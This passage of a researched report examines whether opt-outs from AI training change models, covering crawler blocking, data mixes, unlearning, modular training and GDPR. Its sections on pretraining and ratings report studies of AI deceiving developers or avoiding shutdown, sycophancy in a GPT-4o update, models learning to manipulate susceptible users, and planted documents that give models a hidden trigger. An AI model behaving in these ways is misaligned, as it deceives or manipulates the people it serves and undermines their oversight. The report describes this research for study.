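An opt-out rule barely changes the gender balance of the platform's text because so few people opt out. The other two rules change it a lot, but they also leave much less text. If the platform supplied 2% of a corpus and women wrote half of everything else, women's share of the whole corpus would stay above 49.8% under all three rules.

A gender imbalance also doesn't necessarily mean a difference in values. The survey figures show only what opponents think about AI training. Refusers may well differ from other users in their attitudes to companies and privacy. Lawenda cites research in which protective behaviour online depended less on people's digital skills than on attitudes such as cynicism about privacy. But no published study appears to have compared refusers' writing with that of other users.

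### Which news sites refuse

The evidence about websites is much better. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades news sites for accuracy and political bias. Among the sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones closed the whole site to at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The gap had widened quickly since September 2023, when the shares were 23% and 4.6%.

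That gap probably overstates the difference in what crawlers can collect. Instead of using robots.txt, some sites refuse to send pages to any visitor that identifies itself as an AI crawler. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested this by requesting home pages under two names associated with Anthropic. Misinformation sites refused ClaudeBot about as often as reputable sites did (25.6% and 24.8%), but they refused Anthropic-AI less often (10.2% and 18.0%).

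*Selective Participation in the AI Data Commons* (Zhu, 2026) found a similar gap in published refusals across a larger sample of 9,611 publishers. Of the outlets rated high for accuracy, 47% restricted at least one AI crawler, compared with 8% of those rated low. The refusal rate for training was higher than the rate for AI search by 18 percentage points among accurate outlets and by 4 among the least accurate.

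The direction of any political tilt is less clear. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, measured how many sites block OpenAI's GPTBot and sorted the sites by politics in two ways. They used Media Bias/Fact Check ratings for 3,668 outlets, and they sorted about 15,200 websites by whether registered Democrats or Republicans had shared their links on Twitter.

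| Politics of the site | Blocks GPTBot, sorted by expert rating | Blocks GPTBot, sorted by audience |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 19.6% | 7.3% |
| Centre or mixed | 58.0% | 18.5% |
| Right | 4.1% | 7.0% |

Sites in the political middle refuse most by both the expert ratings and the audience measure. The expert ratings suggest that refusals remove far more left-leaning than right-leaning news, while the audience measure shows almost no difference. An assessor who used only one of these measures could easily predict the wrong shift.

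These refusals may also reflect resources and commercial interests, as at other large sites, rather than an editorial view. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that popularity alone doesn't explain the gap, but they left the influence of size and business model to future work.

### Whether the available text has changed

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb. The share of text from outlets rated high for accuracy fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, and the share from websites with strongly partisan audiences rose from 27.7% to 31.0%. The size of the partisan rise is uncertain because they also report increases of 55% on the left and 44% on the right when comparing the years before and after 2023. They don't claim that refusals caused the change. Common Crawl, which supplies the pages, may also have visited different sites.

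The share of FineWeb that a classifier rated educational rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards, so the general quality of the text didn't fall. A developer who watches only an overall quality score can therefore miss a loss of accurate news.

In *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026) studied opt-outs from AI search. They followed 8,082 news sites from 2022 to 2025 and counted refusals of the crawlers that fetch pages for answers, but not of those that collect training text. As sites refused, the news still open to ChatGPT and Perplexity became less accurate and more right-leaning. The change was small, and the average accuracy score stayed roughly between 2.5 and 2.9 on a scale from 0 to 10. The news open to Gemini changed little.

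The sources Perplexity sent users to got worse, but by less than the pool of sources available to it. When accurate outlets blocked its crawler, much of their traffic went to other accurate outlets that were still open. A training developer could limit the decline in a similar way by filtering for quality or giving reliable sources more weight. Developers who keep using old web snapshots would also avoid part of the shift, although they wouldn't be applying the newer refusals.

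Nobody appears to have tested whether any of these gaps carry over into a trained model. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues didn't examine training sets and make no claim about how models behave. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined datasets but trained nothing. Fan and colleagues did train models with and without the refusing websites, but they tested knowledge and ability, not opinions or manner, and the mix of topics had changed little. The 60.0% and 9.1% therefore describe which sites refuse, and they aren't evidence that models are now more likely to present misinformation as true.

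### What happens when the mix changes

Ceron and colleagues looked for a link between a model's opinions and its training text. They used language models to classify samples of the training text for three open model families, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, with ratios from 1.66 to 2.55 in the pretraining data. Across eight policy issues, the models' positions correlated with those in the text at 0.88 on average.

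That agreement is strong, but it doesn't show that changing the text would change the model. Each correlation rests on only eight issues, and the pretraining datasets agreed with each other even more closely (0.96 on average), so a model would look similar to almost any of them, including ones it never trained on. The result does suggest that ordinary differences in filtering don't change which way a corpus leans overall, although they did change how strong the lean was on foreign and economic policy.

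The figures also allow a rough upper estimate of how far refusals could shift the political balance of training data, though no formula converts that balance into a model's opinions. In Olmo 3's main pretraining data, the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents is 1.77. If all political text disappeared at the rates at which rated news outlets block GPTBot, 19.6% on the left and 4.1% on the right, the ratio would fall to 1.48. The corpus would still lean left, but less than any of the four pretraining datasets in the study. The true change is probably much smaller, since much political text comes from blogs, forums and organisations that refuse less often.

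*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing that training data changes a model's values. It found Chinese state-coordinated media in training data. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), models became more favourable towards the Chinese government when they continued pretraining on that text. Commercial models also gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders when asked in Chinese rather than English.

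In the wider comparison by Waight and colleagues, answers about governments were more favourable in the languages of countries with less media freedom, but this is only a correlation. Language, training data and a developer's moderation rules tend to vary together, and *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* explains that they are difficult to separate from outside. Opt-outs might matter more in a language where one publisher or government supplies much of the text, but none of these studies tested this by removing the text of those who opted out.

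The most controlled experiment concerns text about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One model trained on ordinary text. For the second, they replaced most discussion of AI, about 9% of the text, with other documents. The other two had extra synthetic documents, about 1% of their tokens, which described AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them "misaligned", such as deceiving the developers or avoiding a shutdown.

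| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios that the added documents covered | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The removal was about as large as the 8% that websites' refusals took from English corpora, and it changed the model's choices by 14 to 18 points. But this filter removed documents about one subject, while refusals remove the documents of particular owners, who write about many subjects. Refusals would have a comparable effect only if the people who refuse wrote much of the text about one subject. People who object to AI training might write an unusual amount of criticism of AI, but nobody has measured whether they do.

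Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs. Choosing between two written actions is also very different from acting as an AI agent over a long task.

### Why a few documents can matter and scattered posts usually don't

Tice and colleagues also tried adding the stories of well-behaved AI only in the last 1% of training. These stories came to about 500 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the total. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on about eleven times as much of this text, spread throughout training.

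Other research also suggests that small amounts of data can change a model's behavior. Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that training a finished chatbot on a few thousand examples of insecure code could make it behave badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Souly and colleagues also found that year that a few hundred planted documents could teach models of very different sizes a hidden response to a particular phrase. Attackers could exploit this, so developers screen their data for such documents.

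A prolific writer can easily produce several hundred documents, but one person's posts don't matter as much as the planted or added documents because they are less concentrated. Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 documents describing the same good choice for each scenario that the added stories covered. A person's posts might deal with recipes, football, a sick dog and an election, all of which other people have written about too. The planted phrase works partly because it appears nowhere else, so the model doesn't learn a different response to it from the rest of the corpus. When someone posts an opinion about taxes, the model also learns from millions of other opinions about taxes, so that person's opinion has less influence.

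Small sets have their largest effect near the end of training, when little text follows to overwrite them, but old posts are usually spread through the whole run. These experiments also add text rather than remove it, as an opt-out would.

The exceptions are people whose text nobody else duplicates, such as a moderator who wrote most of the welcoming messages in a small language. Removing those messages could change how politely a model writes in that language. Opt-outs by a whole organised group would also deserve a separate test, because the group might share a view that few others write about.

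### Chats and ratings

Refusals by ordinary users have the best chance of changing a model's values in post-training, because the datasets are small. These datasets are also often one-sided. In Olmo 3's first post-training set, left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by 6.28 to one, and its text takes stronger positions than the pretraining text on five of the eight policy issues. This shows how strongly a small selection can lean, though the imbalance came from how the Olmo developers assembled the set, not from opt-outs.

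Chat data also comes disproportionately from a few people. WildChat, a public dataset from a free chatbot service, contains 4.7 million conversations from 2.6 million users. According to Karnam and colleagues, nearly 95% of those users had only one conversation. A random sample of 300 heavy users (0.011% of all users) accounted for 2.6% of all conversations and 4.2% of all exchanges. Opt-outs by a few heavy users could therefore matter most, unless the developer limits how many chats it takes from each user.

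Heavy users also differ in how they use a chatbot. Among the 300 volunteers, who had at least 100 conversations each, use of ChatGPT as a companion grew over time and those conversations became longer. The most common topics were health and finance. If people with sensitive questions opt out more often, a developer would have fewer real examples of how to answer such questions kindly. That is plausible, but the study didn't compare people who had opted out with people who hadn't.

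User ratings can influence a model more than the chats themselves. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought its changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also acknowledged that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

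The update had looked good in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in small user trials. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release. An assessor who relies on benchmarks or user satisfaction could therefore miss a change in how a model behaves towards users.

This episode shows that ordinary users' ratings can change a model's manner in a single update, so it matters for opt-outs even though they didn't cause it. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had suggested a reason in 2023, when they reported that people comparing two answers tended to prefer the one that matched the user's views and sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one.

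Who gives the ratings can matter a great deal because reward training pushes a model towards whichever answer scores higher, so a narrow majority of raters can decide nearly all of its answers. Pretraining instead teaches a model to reproduce roughly the mix it sees. If 51% of writers favour one style, the model will use that style about half of the time.

Suppose 1,000 users rate pairs of answers, one frank and one flattering, and 510 of them prefer the frank answer. If 51 of these users refuse training and only 10 of the others do, 459 ratings favour the frank answer and 480 favour the flattering one. The majority has flipped because 6% of the users refused. If 700 users had preferred the frank answer, the same number of refusals would have made no difference. (The numbers are invented, and a real developer would combine these ratings with other signals.)

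An account opt-out may not remove a user's ratings, because Anthropic makes an exception for chats that users have given feedback on. People who opt out but never rate anything weren't in the rating data anyway.

Some evidence suggests that who the raters are affects the opinions a model expresses. Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that OpenAI models tuned with human feedback answered opinion surveys more like liberal, well-educated and wealthy Americans than the untuned models did. They noted that these groups resembled the workers OpenAI had reported hiring, although the tuned models also differed from the untuned ones in other ways.

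Rating data from a minority can also produce behaviour that only the minority sees. In 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users, a few of whom rewarded manipulative answers. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating the others normally. An average over all users would hardly show this, so if opt-outs leave a developer with ratings from an unusual group, an assessor should report results separately for different kinds of users.

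### A test an assessor could run

The test has to separate the effect of losing some text from the effect of losing particular people's text. That takes three training sets: the full set, the set without the refusers' text, and the set without an equal amount of text from people who didn't refuse. The effect of who refuses is then

selection effect on M = E[ M(T(D without refusers' text)) ] − E[ M(T(D without matched text)) ]

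D, T and E mean the same as in the formula for the counterfactual effect, and M is one of the four measurements. The full set is a check on how much either removal matters.

Running this experiment on real account opt-outs would require the developer to train on the text of people who had refused. The assessor could instead pay volunteers, as Karnam and colleagues did, and recruit some who have already switched training off. These volunteers could agree to let their chats be used only for the experiment. If 4% of users refuse, finding 300 refusers by chance would take about 7,500 volunteers, so the assessor should recruit them deliberately. People willing to sell their chats for a few dollars may be less protective of their privacy than most refusers, which would make the measured effect too small.

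The steps would be:

1. Compare the two groups' text before training anything. Classify its topics, opinions and tone, and compare the groups' ratings of the same answers. If they barely differ, a large effect on the model is unlikely and the training runs may not be worth their cost.
2. Match each refuser with someone who stayed, by language, topic and amount of text, so that the comparison isn't simply between heavy and light users. Leave the opinions and ratings unmatched, since those are what the test is about.
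3. Repeat the developer's post-training on each of the three sets, starting from the same pretrained model. Use at least five runs per set with different random orders, and keep the language and moderation rules fixed.
4. Put the same opinion statements, borderline requests and false claims to every model, in many wordings. Whoever labels the answers shouldn't know which set a model trained on.
5. Compare the selection effect with the variation between runs, and repeat the comparison for different kinds of users.

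Suppose the models give way to a false claim 20.0% of the time after training on the full set, 20.4% without the matched text and 23.0% without the refusers' text. The selection effect is 2.6 points. If runs on the same set typically differ by 0.8 points, that would be good evidence of a real shift. If they differ by 3 points, the assessor would need many more runs to tell. (These numbers are invented too.)

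To test websites' opt-outs, outsiders could adapt the add-back test suggested earlier for Apertus. They would finish the training once with news from sites that opt out and once with the same amount of news from sites that don't. They should measure the two models' opinions both before and after post-training, because post-training can reverse the difference between them. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the model trained on extra stories of badly behaved AI did worse than the ordinary model before post-training and better afterwards.

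## Choosing a design that makes refusals reach the model

A refusal changes a model only if the developer matches it to the right text, including copies, before training on that text. Many refusals are never matched in this way. A developer can respond by filtering the corpus again before every run, by removing text from a finished model, or by training separate modules that it can leave out later. People can also refuse as a group, so that enough text is missing to affect the model. The evidence on these designs comes from studies of websites, whole datasets, invented people and simulated users. None of these studies tracks how a real account opt-out affects a commercial model.

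### Filtering again before every training run

The simplest fix is to apply refusals again before every training run. The developer keeps its raw text with a record of each document's source, then removes whatever is covered by the refusals in force on that date. Fan and colleagues filtered old web pages by the newest robots.txt files because owners can change those files at any time.

A developer that checks for refusals only while crawling misses many that come later. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled pages from FineWeb-Edu and found that over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from sites that, by August 2025, blocked Common Crawl's crawler from those same pages. Fan and colleagues removed 8% of the same dataset. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's figure is probably higher in part because they sampled high-ranking domains, which refuse more often, and checked seven months later.

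FineWeb-Edu stores each document's web address and collection date, which makes it possible to check individual pages. A developer that discards this information while cleaning its data can't apply later refusals. For posts and chats, a developer needs an account identifier on every document and a list of refusers that it keeps between training runs. Meta seems to keep such a list. Datenschutz Hamburg's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), the regulator's advice to users, explains that an objection from 2024 still counted in 2025 if Meta had confirmed it.

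The developer also has to decide how to treat sites whose robots.txt file is missing or unavailable. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes an open multilingual model whose developers dropped web pages from sites that blocked Common Crawl's crawler in July 2024, and also from sites that had no robots.txt file. Hernández-Cano and colleagues kept a site's pages in the training data for Apertus when the site's robots.txt file was unavailable.

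Source records don't identify copies on other sites. To find those, the developer can turn the refused text into fingerprints, for example one for every run of 50 tokens, and search the rest of the corpus for matches. Fan and colleagues used a similar search to count the copies their filter had missed. A developer could delete the matches instead.

A filter that removes copies of opted-out text would have to decide whose text each match is, because the site that opted out may itself have republished the material, as Medical Xpress often had. Removing only the matching passage, rather than the whole page, would be fairer to a blogger who quoted one paragraph. The filter would still miss paraphrases, as well as facts that enter the new corpus through text generated by an older model.

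Repeated filtering needs no extra training runs, because the developer would train the next model anyway. It doesn't work if the developer continues from an older model's parameters, as with Apertus 1.5. Outsiders can check the filter if the developer publishes its corpus. Otherwise they need either an auditor who can compare the refusal list with the training files, or planted accounts with made-up phone numbers.

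### Retraining only the affected part

When a refusal arrives after training, the developer has to try unlearning. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) sets the strict standard that removing someone's data should produce the same distribution of models as never having trained on it. Retraining from scratch meets this standard but repeats all the training, while the paper's method, SISA, repeats only part of it.

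The developer splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each one independently, and combines the models' answers by voting or averaging. Each document therefore influences only the model trained on its shard. After a refusal, the developer retrains that one model without the document. The developer can also divide each shard into slices, add them one at a time during training, and save the model before adding each slice. Retraining then starts from the last version saved before the model trained on the refused document.

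If training on a whole dataset costs $1 million, splitting the data into ten equal shards and training a model on each cuts the cost of honoring one refusal to $100,000. With four slices per shard, the cost is $100,000 if the data are in the first slice and $40,000 if they are in the last. The average across the four slices is $75,000.

The saving shrinks quickly as refusals accumulate. If K refusals fall at random on S shards, the expected share of shards to retrain is 1 − (1 − 1/S)^K. Without slices, the costs are:

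| Refusals handled together | Shards to retrain, on average | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $100,000 |
| 10 | 6.5 | $651,000 |
| 30 | 9.6 | $958,000 |
| 100 | almost exactly 10 | $1 million |

This agrees with Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that sharding helps only while there are fewer than three requests per shard. They also suggest predicting who is likely to refuse and grouping those people's data together, so that their requests affect fewer shards.

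The SISA experiments used classifiers, not language models. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 deletion requests on the Purchase dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on photos of house numbers. It lost less than two points of accuracy on both datasets. On ImageNet, a much harder image task, it was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests and lost 19 points, because each model saw too little data. Starting from a pretrained model reduced the loss to about two points, but SISA then can't unlearn anything from the pretraining data.

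The 2022 scaling formula suggests that a language model trained on a single shard of 1 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion would have a loss about 0.085 higher, some 40 times the effect of removing the text of all refusing websites. Combining ten such models would recover part of the difference, but the developer would have to run all ten for every answer. *SoK* (2026), a review of unlearning methods, notes that using more shards reduces the computation needed for each deletion but leaves more models to train and maintain. Another review, *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), concludes that exact methods generally fail for models with billions of parameters, and that developers can't add sharding to a model they have already trained.

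In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) instead keeps a single model and records its training run. The developer logs the examples used in every step, the random seeds and the learning rates, and saves checkpoints. After a refusal, the developer goes back to the last checkpoint before the refused data first appeared and repeats the rest of the run, giving those examples zero weight.

Abdullah X tested this on pretrained models that were training further on new text. The replayed 2.8-billion-parameter model had exactly the same parameter values as a model from a separate run without the refused examples. The log took up less than a thousandth of the space of one checkpoint.

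How much training the developer must repeat depends on where the refused examples fall in the run. A single example at a random point means repeating about half of the run on average, and 20 mean repeating about 95%. In the largest test, which removed a random 5% of the examples, the replay took 3,136 seconds and the original run 3,183. Most people's posts are scattered through a corpus, so replay would save little time in pretraining. It could save more for a chatbot user whose conversations all entered near the end of post-training.

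The log also lets an auditor check that the developer followed the recorded procedure. An auditor can't tell from the finished parameters alone whether the developer ever used a particular text.

Even perfect removal can expose the refuser if someone has kept the old model. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models, then fine-tuned them again without a tenth of the data. They compared the old and new models' predictions, because words that are much more probable under the old model are likely to come from the removed text. With Phi-1.5, they used the first half of a removed passage to reproduce the second half exactly in 22.4% of cases, compared with 10.1% using the old model alone and 0.4% using the new one. For Llama 2 7B, comparing the two models' predictions raised the rate only from the old model's 38.4% to 43.8%.

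The danger is greatest with open models, whose earlier versions anyone can download and keep. Retraining can also expose other people's details, as Borkar and colleagues found with email addresses.

### Adjusting the finished model

Approximate unlearning avoids most of the retraining. The developer usually trains the finished model a little further to raise its loss on the refused text, while using ordinary examples to preserve its other abilities. Some methods teach the model to answer "I don't know" instead. Others change only the prompt or how the system picks tokens, so they don't remove the refused text's influence on the parameters. In small experiments, *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) found approximate methods roughly 10 to 100 times faster than retraining, though the timings are rough because several jobs shared one processor.

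The savings are worth little if the data remain in the model. For *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people, each with a birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number. They fine-tuned two open models until the models had memorized every detail, then used five unlearning methods to try to remove some of the details.

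One unlearning method left the removed postcodes recoverable, even though the model answered questions about them with nonsense. The method had pushed the right answers to the bottom of the model's ranking, so Hu and colleagues recovered nearly 97% of the postcodes by choosing the least likely letter or digit at each position. The test involved only five people's postcodes, so the exact rate is uncertain. The same procedure revealed nothing from a comparison model trained without those details, which is good evidence that the unlearned model still held them.

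The "I don't know" method also hid the information without removing it. When Hu and colleagues restricted the model to digits that could form a plausible birth year, its answers were less than a year off on average. A method called negative preference optimization resisted these simple attacks better, but a wider search still came closer to the true postcodes than random guessing. Settings that resisted recovery tended to damage the model's other abilities.

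Removed information can also return without anyone trying to recover it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that an unlearned model tends to recover the removed content when a developer fine-tunes it on harmless data without that content. A model retrained without the content should not recover it this way. Developers fine-tune their models regularly, so a phone number removed in one version could reappear in the next.

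Ordinary posts are especially hard to unlearn selectively. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) found that when facts are part of longer passages, unlearning removes the unwanted facts and the ones worth keeping at similar rates.

Someone who could only chat with the postcode model would probably have concluded that the unlearning had worked. Hu and colleagues argue that auditors therefore need access to the model's internals. An auditor should also fine-tune a copy on unrelated text and repeat the test. Until approximate unlearning methods pass checks like these, they are best used as a stopgap while refusers wait for the next model trained without their data.

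### Training modules that the developer can leave out

A developer can also prepare for refusals by keeping each data owner's influence in a separate part of the model. The main example for language models is FlexOlmo (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), which is a mixture of experts. In this design, each layer contains several alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a router selects which of them process each token. FlexOlmo gives each data owner its own expert.

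1. The developer trains a public model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of public text.
2. Each owner takes a copy, adds an expert and trains that expert on its own data for 50 billion tokens. The public parts stay frozen. Every expert thus learns to work alongside the same public model, so the experts also work together later.
3. The owner hands over the expert and a set of numbers that the router uses to recognise suitable text. The data itself never leaves the owner.
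4. The developer joins the experts into one model. If an owner later refuses, the developer deletes that owner's expert and its router entry without any further training.

Shi and colleagues simulated seven data owners, whose collections included news, code, academic papers and Reddit posts. The combined model scored an average of 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. A smaller version with three owners scored 47.8. A model trained on all the data together scored 51.5 with about twice as much computing, and 46.3 with equal computing. Removing the news expert from the full model made its news writing worse but barely changed its other abilities.

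Deleting an expert removes what the model learned from that owner's collection, but not what the public model learned from copies of the same text. Shi and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the collections separate from the public text. On the real web, the developer would have to filter out copies before training the public model.

FlexOlmo suits publishers and platforms better than individuals. If one Reddit user refused, Reddit would have to retrain an expert built from many people's posts, using about a twentieth as many tokens as the public model was trained on. An expert can also leak its training data while it is in use. When Shi and colleagues gave models the openings of 10,000 documents from the maths collection, they extracted 0.7% of the documents from FlexOlmo and 1.6% from an ordinary model trained on that collection. The public model, which had not been trained on the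 documents, produced 0.1% by chance. Shi and colleagues recommend private training for owners with sensitive data.

Other researchers have criticised parts of the design. *MetaMoE* (2026), which proposes a rival method, shows that the router's starting numbers are an average computed from the owner's private data, so sharing them reveals something about that data. *EMO* (2026) points out that the approach needs a domain label for each document, and these labels can be ambiguous or hard to obtain. Labelling is easy when one publisher supplies its own archive, but difficult for trillions of tokens of mixed web text.

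Labels matter less in GRAM, another modular method. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues developed it to control dangerous capabilities rather than to honour refusals (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026). A single developer trains on all the data in one run but adds a small module for each sensitive domain. Text from a domain always updates that domain's module but only sometimes updates the shared parameters.

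The tests of GRAM used a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching off a module reduced the model's ability in that domain about as much as filtering the domain out of the training data. GRAM needed one training run for all five versions of the model, whereas filtering needed five. Its results stayed close to those of filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters. When some of a domain's documents had no label, GRAM removed the ability far better than filtering did, which is useful because refused text often survives in unlabelled copies.

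Roland and colleagues also tried to restore the removed abilities by fine-tuning on about half a million tokens from each domain. GRAM resisted this better than ordinary unlearning, though they expect more fine-tuning to bring back part of the ability. GRAM can't guarantee that nothing remains of one person's data, because domain text also updates the shared parameters. It can weaken an ability, and an outsider can test this by asking the model domain questions before and after a little fine-tuning.

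### Refusing as a group

In a data strike, people withhold or delete their data together to put pressure on a company. Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019), in *Data Strikes*, simulated strikes against recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. Quartz reported that wrecking Netflix's recommendations would take 30% of its users, about 55 million people at the time.

A strike of that size would affect a large language model much less. Under the 2022 scaling formula, removing 30% of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens raises the loss by about 0.01. Strikers would have to remove about 78% of the corpus to raise the loss by 0.05, a difference small enough for the Norwegian team to treat two models as almost identical.

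*Data Leverage* (2020) describes a more practical option, the targeted strike, in which organisers recruit people with especially valuable data or try to weaken one part of a system. Suppose 100 specialists wrote all 1,000 pages about a rare disease, ten pages each. In the study of trivia questions described earlier, a model's accuracy fell by roughly 10 points for every tenfold drop in relevant documents. If that holds here, the loss depends on how many specialists join and how many of their pages other sites have copied:

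| Specialists who refuse | Accuracy lost if no copies survive | Accuracy lost if half of their pages survive as copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 50 | 3 points | 1.2 points |
| 90 | 10 points | 2.6 points |

The disease and its specialists are invented, but ninety such people could change what a model learns, which millions of ordinary users couldn't. Copies of their work on other sites would still undo about three quarters of their effort, so a strike should include those sites. A hosting company can help by turning on refusals for thousands of sites at once, as Lawenda found in the Czech Republic.

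Developers have other ways to make up for the missing text. They can keep using pages they collected before the strike, or train several times on what remains. Repetition is an imperfect substitute, since the Norwegian model trained without publishers' text made more passes over its smaller corpus and still did worse. Developers can also have an older model write about the subject and train the new one on the result. These methods work best for knowledge that existed before the strike, so strikers have the most influence over models' knowledge of new information, such as this year's treatment guidelines.

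Instead of withholding data, users could put pressure on a company by contributing data to a competitor, as Vincent and Hecht propose in *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage" Against Technology Companies?* The first company doesn't have to delete anything, so the copies it already holds don't weaken the tactic.

A group can also change its data. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) derives limits on what a group can achieve, which its members can calculate beforehand from their own data and the total number of users. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) extends this analysis to several groups acting on one model. Both papers concern classifiers, so the limits may not carry over to chatbots. Private training would also weaken a group's influence. *Crowding Out The Noise*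 (2025) studies this effect with the example of people who put a shared keyword in their résumés to influence how a model sorts them.

Writers have already tried several of these tactics. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) reports that some fan fiction authors took down their public stories, while others wrote sexually explicit ones to spoil the training data. Authors who take their stories down also lose their readers.

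Even a strike that barely changes the model may improve the refusers' bargaining position. A developer that has bought from one gardening writer may need the next one less, but writers who negotiate together can stop it from using a deal with one to weaken another's position. In the economic model in *Market Design for AI* (2026), anyone who sells their work in effect also sells part of everyone else's similar work. This overlap doesn't by itself make the market worse for creators overall, but it determines which of them lose out. Because the developer prefers representative data, the economic model predicts that the market weakens the incentives of innovative creators more than those of creators who follow common trends.

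### Matching the design to the goal

The right design depends on what the person or group wants to achieve. Sharding, replay and modules all require the developer to prepare before training. Without that preparation, the only options for a finished model are full retraining and approximate unlearning.

| Goal | Design | Main cost | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less recall of one person in the next model | Filter again before the run and remove matching copies | Source records for every document and a search of the whole corpus | Planted accounts, or an audit of the refusal list against the training files |
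| Less recall of one person in a model already in use | Retrain the affected shard or replay from a checkpoint, with approximate unlearning as a stopgap | Anything from a small part of the training run to nearly all of it | Training logs for exact methods; for approximate ones, recovery tests on the model's internals, repeated after more fine-tuning |
| Less capability in one domain | Filter out the domain, or train a GRAM module and switch it off | Labels for the domain's text, and some loss of related knowledge | Domain questions before and after a little fine-tuning |
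| A publisher's or platform's right to withdraw later | Give the owner its own FlexOlmo expert | Training the expert and removing copies from the public text | Inspection of the parameters if the developer publishes them |
| Bargaining power | Joint refusal by the people who hold most of the text on a subject, including its copies | Organising the group, and fewer readers for anyone who takes work offline | Models trained with and without the group's text, as in the Norwegian study |

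## Judging what opt-outs achieve beyond the model

When one user opts out, the next model will almost certainly have the same abilities and opinions it would have had anyway. Honoring opt-outs can still help make the developer's training lawful, respect people's wishes, help creators negotiate payment, or lead the public to trust the developer more. The evidence on data protection law is about individual users, while the evidence on copyright and licensing is about websites, publishers and authors.

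### Legal cover under data protection law

Article 6 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, lists six legal grounds for using personal data. Consent is only one of them, though reporters often write that European law requires it, as Cole did when explaining Meta's objection form. Another is a company's "legitimate interest", which applies if the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh it. Anyone whose data a company uses on this ground can object under Article 21, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

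Meta relied on legitimate interest as its legal basis for training on EU users' public posts in 2025. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, had accepted that a legitimate interest can justify AI training, but it left regulators to weigh the interests in each case. Meta overstated this when it said the Board had affirmed its approach.

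The Higher Regional Court of Cologne did this weighing in May 2025, when Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked it to stop the training. The judges applied a three-part test from the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice:

1. The company must have a legitimate interest. Commercial interests count, and Meta had described a specific one, an assistant adapted to regional habits.
2. The company must need the data. The consumer group suggested using anonymised or synthetic data instead, and argued that Meta had to show a need for every single item. The judges saw no reliable alternative and refused to set requirements that no developer could meet.
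3. The interests of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's. This depends mainly on whether they could reasonably expect the use and how much it affects them.

The opt-out mattered in the third part, where the judges treated three kinds of data differently.

| Data | Could the person expect AI training? | Can the person refuse? | Why the court allowed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user's own public posts since 26 June 2024, the start date Meta first announced | Yes | Yes | Users had to expect it |
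| A user's own older posts | No | Yes | Users can prevent it by objecting or making the posts private |
| Posts about someone else | The court didn't rely on this | Only through the account holder | The effect on the person is fairly small |

The opt-out was the main reason Meta won on the older posts, which could cover many years of someone's life. But the court also allowed training on posts about other people without an opt-out for them, so it might have allowed the training without one. Rouse, an intellectual property firm, concluded that opt-outs and transparency can support a company's legal defence.

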